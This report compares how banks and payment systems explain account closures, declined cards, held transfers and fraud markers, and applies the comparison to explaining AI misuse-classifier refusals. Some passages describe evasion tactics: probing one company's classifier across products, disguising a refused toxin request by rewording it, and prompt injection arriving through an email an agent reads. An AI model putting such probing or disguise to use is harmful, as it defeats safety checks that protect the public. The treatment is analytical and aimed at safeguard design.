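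A report that asks for consent is meant to help the police, but also to let the firm avoid liability for the payment, according to Home Office guidance that the High Court quoted. An employee who fails to report a suspicion can face up to five years in prison, whereas HSBC paid no damages for an honest report that turned out to be wrong. Banks therefore have good reason to report doubtful cases, and a large number of reports is weak evidence that they have found much crime.

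Banks also close accounts for commercial reasons. Eight major banks closed just under 142,000 small-business accounts in one year, according to City A.M.'s *Business 'debanking' complaints nearly double in a year*. Their stated reasons included risk appetite and a lack of information from the customer, as well as concerns about crime. Some MPs suspected the real reasons were mainly cost and reputation. British banks are largely free to close accounts for such reasons. The FCA noted that there is no universal right to a bank account and that firms may decide on commercial and risk grounds if they follow the relevant rules, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs* (2023).

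Political closures get the most attention. In 2023 the politician Nigel Farage accused Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, of trying to close his account because of his beliefs. The FCA then asked 34 firms about their closures. It concluded that politics was not the main reason for any closure in the year to June 2023, but GRIP's *FCA says bank accounts were not closed for political reasons* reports that this finding relied on information from the firms themselves. This is weak evidence, because the firms would have had reason to hide political closures, and customers who were never given a reason could hardly contradict them.

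Explaining an account closure might prejudice an investigation only if the bank closed the account because it suspected a crime. A bank that drops a small business because it is unprofitable, for example, has no investigation to protect. But if banks may stay silent about every closure, customers can't tell whether they were suspected of a crime, and banks can also hide bad commercial or political reasons.

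### The British rules of April 2026

In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) took effect on 28 April 2026. The regulations require a bank or other payment firm to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months. The notice must include an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why the account is closing. It must also say how to complain to the firm and describe any right to take the complaint to an ombudsman.

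A firm need not send any notice, and so need not explain itself, in these cases:

- It has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the service in connection with a serious crime.
- It can't complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires.
- It reasonably believes that the customer is likely to be committing an offence in the course of supplying goods or services, and is using the account for it.
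- Immigration law requires the closure, or the government or the FCA orders it.

A customer who abuses staff, or who lied to get the account, loses the 90 days but still gets an explanation. Where the duty to explain conflicts with another legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off, the other duty prevails "to the extent of the conflict". The bank can therefore leave out the part of an explanation that would be illegal to give, but it must still give the rest.

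The serious-crime exception is narrower than the duty to report. It applies only if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the crime. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), an earlier draft required a reasonable belief, and the Treasury lowered the threshold after firms objected. But a bank must report even a suspicion that has no reasonable grounds, as *K v NatWest* established. A bank with such a suspicion would have to report the customer and still send a notice, with an explanation that leaves out the report.

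The rules also make it easier for a customer who gets no reason to guess that the bank suspects a crime. When banks rarely explained closures, a customer could infer almost nothing from getting no reason, but the omission stands out if most customers get a detailed one. The crime agency uses the same argument for refusing to confirm or deny. The other exceptions make the guess somewhat less certain, since a bank might also give no reason because a background check has failed. The British government seems to have accepted the remaining risk of revealing a bank's suspicions for the sake of customers who would otherwise never get a reason.

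These rules have had little time to work. They cover only contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, so no closure with the full 90 days' notice could have taken effect under them before 27 July. According to Which?, firms can choose whether to extend them to customers with earlier contracts. Businesses larger than micro-enterprises can agree to give up the protection. The Treasury expects the change to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years and puts no monetary value on the benefits to customers.

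In a committee debate recorded in Hansard (2025), an MP who supported the rules asked why they had no clause requiring a review, and whether some people would now find it harder to open an account. The second concern is reasonable, because a bank that has to justify closing an account may be more cautious about opening one. The people most exposed are applicants for basic accounts, which the largest banks must offer to people who don't qualify for an ordinary one. Jersey Evening Post's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report* gives a refusal rate of up to 35.7% for these applications in the middle of the FCA's range, compared with 6.7% for personal accounts generally. The new rules partly address this concern, because a bank that gives a reason for refusing a basic account must now make it specific, unless that would be unlawful.

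### The American approach

The United States has focused on which reasons a bank may act on. President Trump's "fair banking" order of August 2025 targeted banks that turn customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business. In October 2026 the regulator of national banks reported that policies at nine major banks may have restricted customers on such grounds, according to IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026). This doesn't contradict the FCA's finding, which came from asking firms why they had closed accounts, because a bank can have such a policy without closing many accounts under it.

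American banks may explain a closure as long as they don't reveal a suspicious activity report, but they don't have to explain it. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argued that regulators should make explanations mandatory. Without an explanation, it is hard for a customer to enforce a ban on closing accounts for political reasons, because they need to know the reason to claim it was forbidden.

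### A reviewer who sees the reasons

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers at no charge to the customer, can decide whether a bank acted fairly in closing an account without passing the bank's evidence on to the customer. The complaint-handling rules in the FCA's handbook let an ombudsman accept information in confidence, so that the other side gets only an edited version, a summary or a description.

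An ombudsman can consider more than the court could in Shah's lawsuit, which was limited to whether HSBC's suspicion was honest. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so can criticise a bank that was sincere but careless, for example because it never asked its own account manager an obvious question.

Few customers complain to the ombudsman. Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* reports that it received 3,858 complaints about account closures in 2023–24, up from 2,683 the year before. In the same year banks ended about 408,000 customer relationships over financial crime alone, so there was fewer than one complaint for every 100 relationships ended. Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures* adds that complaints from businesses rose by 81%, to 666. Some of the customers who didn't complain were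 no doubt guilty, and others will have found another bank. But some may not have known that they could complain, and the new rules don't help them much. The closure notice must mention the ombudsman, but a bank may omit the notice when it suspects serious crime, so the customers who are told least about the closure may also not be told where to complain.

The main objection to confidential review is that customers can't answer evidence they never see. HSBC's file on Shah showed an exceptionally large sum, a high-risk country and a transfer that was reversed within weeks. An ombudsman who read only that file might well have sided with the bank. The best answer to this evidence was that someone had tried to get into Shah's Swiss account, but he couldn't have known he needed to prove this.

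Defenders of the system can reply that the ombudsman can question the customer. A careful reviewer might ask any customer with a large transfer, "Why did you move the money to London, and can you show me any messages about it?", so the question reveals little about what the bank suspected. The ombudsman can then compare the answer with the bank's evidence. A summary can also tell the customer roughly what is at issue without identifying an employee or an investigation, much as the Court of Appeal proposed for trials.

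That reply has merit, but it depends on the reviewer thinking of the right question. A customer who saw the evidence might spot a mistaken identity or a misread date that no outsider would think to ask about. Confidential review is still clearly better than no review, and it gives criminals very little information. Someone using the ombudsman to probe a bank's monitoring would have to complain under the name on the account and wait for a decision. If the complaint were rejected, they would learn only that the bank's reasons had been good enough.

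## How much do payment systems say when they decline a card or hold a transfer?

A bank usually approves or refuses an online card payment within two seconds, which leaves no time to ask the customer questions. A customer whose payment is refused by mistake therefore has to rely on the message at the checkout. That message passes through several companies, and some of them know more about the refusal than they pass on.

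### From the bank to the checkout page

When someone buys shoes online, the shop sends their card details to a payment processor, which forwards the payment request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank's automated systems then assess signals such as spending habits, the account balance and the card data, according to *Declines*, part of the merchant guide from Stripe, a large processor. If the bank refuses the payment, it sends back a response code, which Stripe translates into its own decline code for the merchant. The merchant decides what to show the customer.

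Stripe lists 50 decline codes for card payments. For four of them, it tells the merchant to keep the real reason from the customer.

| What the merchant learns | What Stripe advises |
|---|---|
| The security code is wrong | Ask the customer to try again with the correct code |
| The card has expired | Ask for another card |
| The account has too little money | Ask for another way to pay |
| Someone has reported the card lost | Show only a generic decline |
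| Someone has reported the card stolen | Show only a generic decline |
| Stripe suspects fraud | Show only a generic decline |
| The payment matches the merchant's own block list | Show only a generic decline |

A thief who learns that the owner has reported a card missing can switch to another. If the thief learns that the payment looked fraudulent, they can change the amount or delivery address and try again. The usual advice after a generic decline is to contact the bank that issued the card. That is little use to a thief, but the real owner can prove who they are and ask the bank for the reason.

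A customer who sees the generic message can't tell whether anyone suspects them, because the message also has innocent causes. Stripe describes the reason for about a dozen of its codes as unknown, and Stripe's *A complete list of card decline codes* warns merchants that they won't always see the exact code. Customers of an Australian bank similarly can't tell from a routine phone call whether they are under suspicion.

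The advice to contact the bank is poor when the bank didn't refuse the payment. Stripe's fraud filter or the merchant's block list can block a payment, and the customer gets the same generic message either way. An honest customer who phones the bank may learn only that the card works.

Stripe's *Card declines* recommends that merchants retry a charge at most eight times, because banks may treat further attempts as potential fraud and decline more legitimate charges. Stripe's *Error codes* says that after too many declines, the merchant has to wait 24 hours before charging the card again. The wait limits guessing, but it also stops an honest customer who keeps mistyping a number.

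Developers who build products on an AI model are in a similar position to these merchants. Anthropic tells them the policy area behind a refusal, and they decide what their own users see. But a merchant is rarely the person using the stolen card, whereas someone who wants to probe a misuse classifier can open a developer account and receive the more detailed message directly.

### Guessing a security code across many shops

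An honest customer needs to know when their security code is wrong, and telling a thief the same thing rules out only one of a thousand possible codes. But *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, Arief and colleagues, 2017) showed that a thief could combine such answers from many shops and use them as a query oracle, testing guesses until one is accepted.

Their attack starts with a card number, which criminals can buy in bulk, and looks for the expiry date and the three-digit security code. Cards are typically valid for up to 60 months, so the date has at most 60 possible values, and the code has at most 1,000. A thief who had to guess both at once might need up to 60,000 attempts (60 × 1,000). But some shops checked only the card number and the date. The thief could find the date there in at most 60 attempts, then find the code in at most 1,000 more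 at shops that also checked it. The maximum falls to 1,060 attempts because the thief can confirm the date before guessing the code.

Ali and colleagues studied the payment pages of 389 of the most visited commercial websites.

| What the site checked | Number of sites | What an attacker could guess there |
|---|---|---|
| Card number and expiry date | 26 | The expiry date |
| Those two and the security code | 291 | The security code |
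| Those three and the address | 25 | The postcode |
| 3D Secure, in which the issuing bank checks the customer | 47 | Nothing |

Most sites limited guessing, with 276 allowing 6 to 10 attempts and only 6 setting no limit. But an attacker could still try every possible security code by making ten guesses at each of a hundred sites.

The researchers wrote a program to do this and tested it on seven of their own Visa cards. It found every card's expiry date and security code. They report that an attacker using 30 sites could get the correct information within four seconds. That matches the time needed to find the expiry date, which takes up to 60 guesses, or two per site at about two seconds each. At the same pace, trying all 1,000 security codes would take just over a minute, if the sites allowed that many attempts. In a further test, the researchers used card details from the program to open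 a bogus account and send money to India, where a contact collected it. The whole process took 27 minutes.

Each shop received only a few wrong entries, which any customer might make. Mastercard's network could connect attempts at different shops and detected the attack after fewer than ten of them. Visa's network did not stop it, even though the researchers guessed security codes more than 11,000 times.

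Ali and colleagues told Visa and 36 of the largest vulnerable sites what they had found. Four weeks later, eight of the sites had changed their checks. Six had slowed or limited repeated attempts, and one of the six went from unlimited attempts to 100 per card per day. The other two had started to ask for an address, which didn't help because it gave attackers a way to test guesses about addresses too. Ali (2019) again judged the security of online card payments inadequate in a doctoral thesis, *Does the online card payment system unwittingly facilitate fraud?* These results describe the card networks of the 2010s and are not evidence that the attack still works.

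3D Secure was the more reliable defence, because the issuing bank sees every attempt on the card, whichever shop it comes from. But merchants had a good reason to avoid it. Ali and colleagues cite figures from the payment company Adyen showing that up to 43% of American customers and 55% of Chinese customers gave up when the extra login screen appeared.

A card has the same security code at every shop, but each AI company sets its own decision boundary, so answers from one company's classifier are only a rough guide to another's. The attack applies more closely to a company that runs the same classifier in several products and reveals different things in each. If its developer service shows the policy area but its chat app hides it, an attacker can learn the area from the developer service and test rewordings in the app. The company has to consider what its products' answers reveal together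 and count attempts across all of them.

### When the customer is the likely victim

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, often for an investment that doesn't exist. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help, because the real account holder is making the payment. The Financial Ombudsman Service received about 31,300 fraud and scam complaints in 2025, about 20,000 of them from people who had authorised the payment.

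Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold such payments for longer while they investigate. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) set out the procedure for transfers in sterling within the UK:

1. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the payment results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It has until the end of the business day after it receives the order to establish them.
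2. It may then delay the payment, but only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide.
3. By the same deadline, it must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it, and any information or action it needs from them, unless this would be unlawful.
4. The delay must end as soon as the bank has done what it needs to, and at the latest by the end of the fourth business day after it received the order.

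The bank must also cover any interest and charges the payer incurs as a direct result, whether or not the suspicion was correct. By contrast, a developer who uses Anthropic's models can be charged for a mistaken refusal.

The reasons a bank gives for holding a transfer have to be fairly specific. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that the notice should help the payer understand the risks the bank has identified, including its grounds for suspicion, even if the bank doesn't need any more information from the payer. In its *Policy submission*, the consumer group Which? had asked for a stronger duty in the law itself, so that the reasons would be of more practical use to the payer.

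An explanation can stop this kind of fraud because the criminal depends on the payer believing a false story. Suppose a bank delays a payment of £8,000 and tells the customer that the investment firm she is paying isn't authorised. She can look the firm up and decide not to pay. She can also tell the bank how she found the firm, which the bank can't see from the transaction. If the bank refused the payment without explaining why, she might trust the criminal more than the bank and send the money from an account elsewhere. Firms raised this problem when the FCA consulted them, and the final guidance confirms that firms may try to dissuade the payer from paying by another route. EMM Legal, a law firm, writes in its summary, *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, that the aim is to "break the fraudster's spell".

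The explanation may still reach the criminal, who could be on the phone telling the victim what to say. The criminal then learns what the bank noticed and can prepare the next victim better. But if the bank gave no reasons, the current victim would have less reason to doubt the criminal and be more likely to lose the money.

Under the FCA's guidance, however, the bank should not notify the payer if its enquiries make it suspect that the payer is involved in the fraud. It also can't use the new power to delay a payment if it suspects only the payer, because the power covers fraud by other people. The recipient's bank may be subject to money-laundering rules over the same transfer, including the ban on tipping off. The payer's bank may therefore explain its suspicions to the payer while the recipient's bank has to keep its own from the recipient.

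The FCA had also planned to publish a list of risk factors and types of fraud that might justify a delay. Some respondents supported this as a way to protect legitimate payments. Most of those who commented on the list wanted to change or remove it, because fraud keeps evolving and a list might push banks to delay any payment that matched. The FCA removed the list. Its summary of the objections doesn't mention any concern that criminals would read it.

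### How a customer discovers a fraud marker

A declined card affects one purchase, but a bank can also warn other firms about a customer. Many British firms share such warnings through the National Fraud Database, run by the fraud-prevention organisation Cifas. Rowe reports in *Fraud figures* that Cifas members recorded more than 444,000 cases in the database in 2025, the highest number in any year. The total is not a count of suspects, because nearly three quarters of the cases were linked to identity fraud or the takeover of someone's account or other service, where the person named may be the victim.

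An entry, or "marker", can stay on the database for up to six years. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* warns that people with a mistaken marker may be unable to open a bank account or get a mortgage. Cifas' *Information for consumers* says other members cannot reject an applicant just because of a marker and must investigate further.

A firm needs stronger evidence to record a fraud marker against someone than to file a suspicious activity report. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* require reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime, and evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous". The firm must usually also have refused or withdrawn a product because of the fraud. The principles also give people a right to know how firms reached decisions about them.

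In practice, a person may have to discover the marker before they can use that right. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2025 decision *DRN-5623832*, Mrs A had applied to Halifax for a mortgage. Halifax found discrepancies in her tax documents, turned her down and recorded a marker for a false application, which she discovered later. She told the ombudsman that she couldn't provide evidence in her defence because she didn't know why Halifax had recorded the marker. The ombudsman found that Halifax hadn't needed to notify her but could have explained more once she complained. The marker stayed because Halifax had enough evidence for it.

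A bank has less reason to keep quiet about a marker than about a report to the police. Mrs A already knew that Halifax had refused her, so telling her about the marker would have revealed only that other lenders could see a warning. Telling her which figures didn't match would have been riskier, because a forger given that information could correct them in the next application.

Credit reports show only the markers that protect victims, so a suspect has to ask Cifas for a copy of their data to see any others. The request is free, but may require proof of identity, and Cifas must answer within a month of receiving a complete one. The person then has to complain to the firm that recorded the marker, which typically takes up to eight weeks. Cifas reviews the case only after that, as its *Complaints Form* explains, so the review could be about three months away when the person first asks for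 their data. They can also take a complaint about a financial firm to the ombudsman once the firm has had a chance to respond.

### How often do challenges succeed?

The figures on how often complaints succeed are old and cover very few people. Cifas' *Consumer Affairs* reports that Cifas reviewed 109 complaints in 2016 and decided 13% of them, about 14, in the individual's favour. In 2015 it was 20% of 88, or about 18. These rates are a poor measure of how many markers are wrong, because firms settle most disputes before they reach Cifas, and people who never discover a marker can't complain about it.

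More recent figures are less specific. Thousands of people complain to the ombudsman about markers. In 2025/26 it upheld 30% of complaints across all financial products, not just those about markers (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, 2026). Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, refused a request for its own statistics on complaints about markers (ICO, *IC-390844-H7K1*, 2025).

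Individual decisions at least show what kinds of mistakes happen:

- Santander recorded a marker against a man who had applied for a loan, and later accepted that his application was genuine. An investigator recommended removing the marker and paying him £200, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650*.
- TSB recorded one against a woman whose cousin had misused her account. Quinn (2025), in *DRN-5950965*, told the bank to remove it for lack of evidence that she was involved, but awarded no compensation because her actions had made the misuse possible.
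- Monzo recorded one against a man it suspected of moving money for criminals. The ombudsman was not convinced that he had done so knowingly and wanted the marker removed, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5652095*.

Monzo asked the man about the payment before recording the marker, as banks are supposed to. Asking first gives customers a chance to explain, even if nobody tells them that a marker may follow. But it works only if the bank takes the answer seriously, and in this case an outside reviewer did so rather than Monzo.

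### Who is probably reading the explanation?

These practices make sense if a firm weighs who is likely to read an explanation against what each reader could do with it. Suppose a share p of the readers are innocent. An explanation is then worth giving if:

- p × benefit to an innocent reader > (1 − p) × harm from informing an attacker.

When a bank delays a transfer to protect the payer, the payer is almost certainly innocent, and an explanation may protect their savings. Someone who tries to use a card that its owner has reported stolen is probably not innocent, and the owner already knows about the theft. The case for explaining is harder to judge when a payment only looks fraudulent. Many of the customers affected may be innocent, but they can usually phone the bank or use another card, so an explanation at the checkout is worth less to them.

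Fraud markers show that even a suspect can safely learn quite a lot if the process is slow enough. Someone facing six years of refused applications can tolerate the wait for a request to Cifas or a complaint to the ombudsman, but both are too slow for a criminal who wants to test a thousand guesses.

For a misuse classifier, p is high on most subjects because most flagged requests are harmless. The benefit of an explanation can also be larger than at a checkout, because the user has no bank to phone for the real reason. But if the subject is biological weapons, the possible harm is far greater than the loss from a stolen card, so the same value of p can justify an explanation in one policy area and not in another.

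Sometimes the AI user is like the deceived payer. For example, the user may not know about an injection attack if only their AI agent has read the email containing the harmful instruction. A company that stops the agent has good reason to show the user the passage that triggered the classifier, because the user can then delete the email and warn others. The attacker may be able to test other wordings by sending more emails, but doesn't automatically see the explanation.

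## Does keeping detection rules secret reduce evasion?

American banks apply one detection rule that is public. If a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank must send the government a currency transaction report. The report isn't an accusation, and a busy restaurant may trigger one every week. But because the threshold is public, a customer who wants to avoid a report knows to split the cash into smaller deposits, such as $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Wednesday.

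Congress therefore added a second rule (31 U.S.C. 5324), which makes the splitting itself a crime called structuring. According to FinCEN (2025), structuring can involve any amount of cash, at any number of banks and on any number of days, as long as the purpose is to evade the reports. Two deposits of $9,000 on different days are legal unless the customer split the money to avoid a report.

### Whose money did the government seize?

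Under Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the government can use a civil process, which requires no conviction, to seize money involved in structuring. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector for tax matters, examined a random sample of such seizures made by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors could classify 278 investigations.

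| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---|
| The money came from a crime or played a part in another crime | 26 |
| The money was lawful, but there was a tax violation | 21 |
| The money was lawful, and there was no sign of any offence except structuring | 231 |

91% of the cases involved lawful money. The government kept $17.1 million from the 231 owners in the last row. Most of the lawful money belonged to businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

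Many of these owners had probably still broken the law. To prove structuring, the government has to show that someone split transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that the government also had to show the person knew splitting was illegal, but Congress then changed the law to remove that requirement. In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owner knew about some kind of form and admitted to staying under $10,000 on purpose, even though the report would have revealed nothing criminal.

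Other owners had better explanations. Some had insurance that restricted how much cash they could handle, and some said that a friend or a bank employee had told them to stay under $10,000. TIGTA counted 54 cases with a reasonable explanation, and in 43 of them found no evidence that investigators had considered it. The investigators relied mainly on the pattern of deposits. Of 235 sets of case documents, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, but 68 also listed some above $10,000, which someone avoiding reports would not normally make. Only six sets showed any sign that investigators had talked to the owner before the seizure. The IRS said it often seized first so that nobody could move the money.

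The sample covers only civil seizures based mainly on structuring, so the 91% doesn't estimate how many people who split deposits are honest. The sample may miss drug dealers whom prosecutors charged with something more serious. A lack of evidence of another crime also doesn't prove there wasn't one, and TIGTA thought many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance. But the seizure programme's stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that measure it mostly took money from the wrong people. The IRS replied that the law didn't require the money to have an illegal source.

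The IRS had already said in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014, before the change, to 22 in fiscal year 2015, although they had already been falling. The agency later wrote to owners inviting them to ask for their money back, and the Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that it had reviewed petitions in 256 cases that had gone through the courts. A 2019 law made the limit permanent. The IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime, according to Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*.

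Structuring is still a crime, but in October 2025 FinCEN and four other regulators confirmed that banks don't have to file a suspicious activity report just because transactions are near $10,000. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the currency reports. A Treasury official had called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend effort reporting legitimate businesses for structuring, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. The Treasury is now considering higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

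### A reworded request looks like a split deposit

A user who rewords a refused request is in much the same position as the shopkeeper with $9,000. The toxicologist complies with the rule if she deletes a sentence about purification because she doesn't need the answer, while an attacker who keeps the question but calls the toxin a food flavouring evades it. Both appear in the operator's logs as a refusal followed by a similar request that passed.

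Most people who reword requests are probably innocent, even if attackers do it far more often. In the earlier calculation, a classifier flagged 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose attackers reword each flagged request ten times and honest users reword theirs once. Of the resulting 5,950 or so rewordings, about 84% would come from honest users. An operator that treats rewording as misconduct would mostly punish people who were trying to follow the rules.

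An AI provider would do better to check whether the reworded request still contains the dangerous part. Banks apply a similar test of purpose to deposits near $10,000. The provider could also ask the user for an explanation before closing the account. And it should tell users whether rewording is allowed. The law against structuring, or splitting deposits to stay under the threshold, catches people who know about the threshold but not the ban. OpenAI's help page advises users to retry with a narrower request, so a penalty for doing that would punish them for following the company's advice.

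### When should the police announce their patrols?

People evaded the published cash threshold, but that doesn't show a secret one would have worked better. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding to analyse when enforcers benefit from announcing what they will check. Suppose the police can watch 20 of a region's 100 miles of road. If they keep the locations secret, speeding drivers face a 20% risk of being caught on any given mile. If they announce that all the patrols will be within a certain 50-mile zone, the risk is 40% in the zone and zero outside it.

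| Drivers slow down if the risk is at least | Secret patrols | Announced 50-mile zone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | They slow down on all 100 miles | They slow down on 50 miles |
| 40% | They slow down nowhere | They slow down on 50 miles |

Secrecy spreads the risk of being caught across everyone, so it deters people only if that lower risk is enough. Suppose the police can watch a share p of the road, and drivers are deterred only if the risk of being caught is at least r. If p is at least r, secrecy deters everyone. If p is smaller, secrecy deters nobody, and the police do best by announcing a zone that covers p/r of the road and concentrating enforcement there, which raises the risk in the zone to r.

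Lazear's main subject was school tests. He concluded that teachers should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult, because they might otherwise not study at all. A vaguer standard works better for more able pupils, who will then study more of the material.

The police can also concentrate enforcement on certain days. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that occasional periods of intense policing, chosen at random, can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. With the numbers above, the police could patrol at double strength on half of all days and not at all on the others. If drivers knew each morning whether the police would be patrolling, they would slow down on half of all days instead of never.

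An AI company's classifier can read every request, so it covers more than a police patrol can. Human reviewers are scarcer, and the company could announce that they are concentrating on one kind of abuse. This makes sense for romance scams or spam, where stopping half of the abuse is an achievement, but much less sense for biological weapons. In the speeding model, every mile matters equally and some speeding outside the zone is tolerable, but a company can't tolerate weapon-makers moving to subjects that nobody is reviewing.

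### How hiding a threshold can cause mistakes

In Lazear's model, drivers decide only whether to speed, but people facing a classifier can also change how they appear to it. Hardt and colleagues modelled this in 2016 and called it strategic classification. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model and then examines what happens if the classifier is secret.

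A firm first chooses a classifier f, which gives +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. Each user has features x and can change them to u at a cost c(x, u). The user picks the u that maximises:

- f(u) − c(x, u)

Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so a user the firm would refuse will make the change if it costs less than 2. The firm anticipates this when it chooses f.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 600. Anyone can add up to 30 points by moving money between accounts, but adding more costs more than the loan is worth. The bank publishes a threshold of 630. Everyone with a true score between 600 and 629 raises it to 630 and gets a loan, while for anyone below 600, reaching 630 isn't worth the cost. The bank lends to exactly the people it wants to, even though its rule is public and applicants are manipulating their scores.

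Now suppose the bank keeps the 630 threshold secret and applicants guess that it is 625. Those between 600 and 624 raise their scores to 625. Those between 625 and 629 do nothing, because they think they already qualify. The bank refuses everyone between 600 and 629 because their guess was 5 points too low. If applicants guess 640 instead, those between 600 and 609 give up because they think they can't reach it.

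Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the firm's error rate the "price of opacity". They proved that hiding the classifier always makes it less accurate if the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the error rate under openness. Each changed outcome either creates a mistake or corrects one, and hiding the classifier can't correct more mistakes than the open classifier made. So if there are more than twice as many changes as original mistakes, most of the changes must create mistakes.

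The researchers also simulated applicants using 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Each applicant tried to work out the secret rule from examples of other people's results. With few examples, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the bank turned away roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under an open rule. When each applicant had seen 4,096 examples, the increase was still about 4 points. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but she changed them because most of the people she knew had been refused, and the bank refused her as a result.

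These results assume that the firm has already raised its threshold to allow for manipulation. The bank could instead set the threshold at 600 and keep it secret. If nobody then manipulates their score, the bank again makes no mistakes, and honest applicants don't have to shuffle anything. Anthropic's argument that invisible safeguards can target misuse more narrowly follows the same logic, which depends on people not reacting. Hardt and colleagues, quoted by Ghalme and colleagues, warned that secrecy is "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the decisions.

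Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a rule can also make it more accurate in some cases. In the bank example, suppose fraudsters can add 60 points while honest applicants can still add only 30. With a public threshold of 630, fraudsters with true scores as low as 570 get loans. If the bank raises the threshold to keep them out, it also shuts out honest people. If the threshold were secret, some fraudsters would misjudge it and add too few points. Misuse classifiers may often face a similar imbalance, because a determined attacker will spend days disguising a request, while a student with a biology question will give up after two refusals.

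### Users who respond to last month's rule

AI companies retrain their classifiers, so what users have learned about them goes out of date. For example, after Anthropic relaxed its biology classifier in August, a researcher who had learned in June to avoid certain questions might have kept avoiding them for no reason.

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model a similar situation mathematically. A firm makes decisions about one person after another and can change its classifier each time. In the open version, everyone sees the current classifier. In the hidden version, people see only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each classifier counts γ times as much as the one that came after it. If γ is close to 0, people respond almost only to the latest one, and if it is close to 1, they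 give old ones almost equal weight.

In the worst cases, hiding the current classifier multiplied the firm's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) in some settings, or ten if γ is 0.9. In other settings, the factor was the largest number of different kinds of people who can make themselves look the same. That number could be very large for text, since people with many different purposes can send the same question.

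These are worst-case theorems, not measurements. They assume that a perfect classifier exists and that the firm finds out after each decision whether that decision was right. An AI company rarely finds out what a refused user would have done with the answer. Shao and colleagues also assume that people want a favourable decision and will change their features to get it, which is true of both the student and the attacker. But the theorems count wrongly refusing the student as equal to wrongly helping the attacker.

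A firm whose classifier makes random choices must also decide whether to reveal each choice before people respond. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) found that revealing them can help against people who merely want approval. When the choices were revealed, the firm's extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, shrank toward zero as a share of its decisions, but in some examples with hidden choices they remained a constant share. Hiding the choices works better against an adversary who picks the hardest cases in order to cause mistakes. The method for open classifiers includes approving everyone now and then, so that people have no reason to disguise themselves. A lender could perhaps accept that, but an AI company couldn't occasionally answer every question about nerve agents.

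### Is gaming as common as operators fear?

Legal scholars disagree about how seriously to take operators' fear of gaming, which means changing what a system measures without changing what it is meant to assess. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Bambauer and Zarsky describe gaming as a series of moves in which people adapt to an algorithm and its operator then adapts to them. They argue that both gaming and the measures against it have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy.

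On this view, the harm from gaming a classifier depends on who does it and why. An innocent programmer who renames a variable called "virus" to avoid being blocked makes the classifier's decision more accurate, while an attacker who renames a toxin makes it less accurate. Preventing gaming also has drawbacks, because a classifier that ignores everything people can change may have to rely on weaker evidence or block more broadly.

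Cofone and Strandburg (2019) are more sceptical of operators. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, they argue that even people who know exactly how a system works can game it in only a narrow range of situations, and that operators tend to want more secrecy than is good for society. For example, a borrower who learns that late payments lower her score can't erase them. If she starts paying on time, she has become a better borrower, which is what the lender wanted.

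The same distinction applies to misuse classifiers. Some triggers, such as a request for the quantities in a synthesis, are hard to remove without removing the danger. Others are superficial, such as a particular word or the format of a known jailbreak, and an attacker can replace them in seconds.

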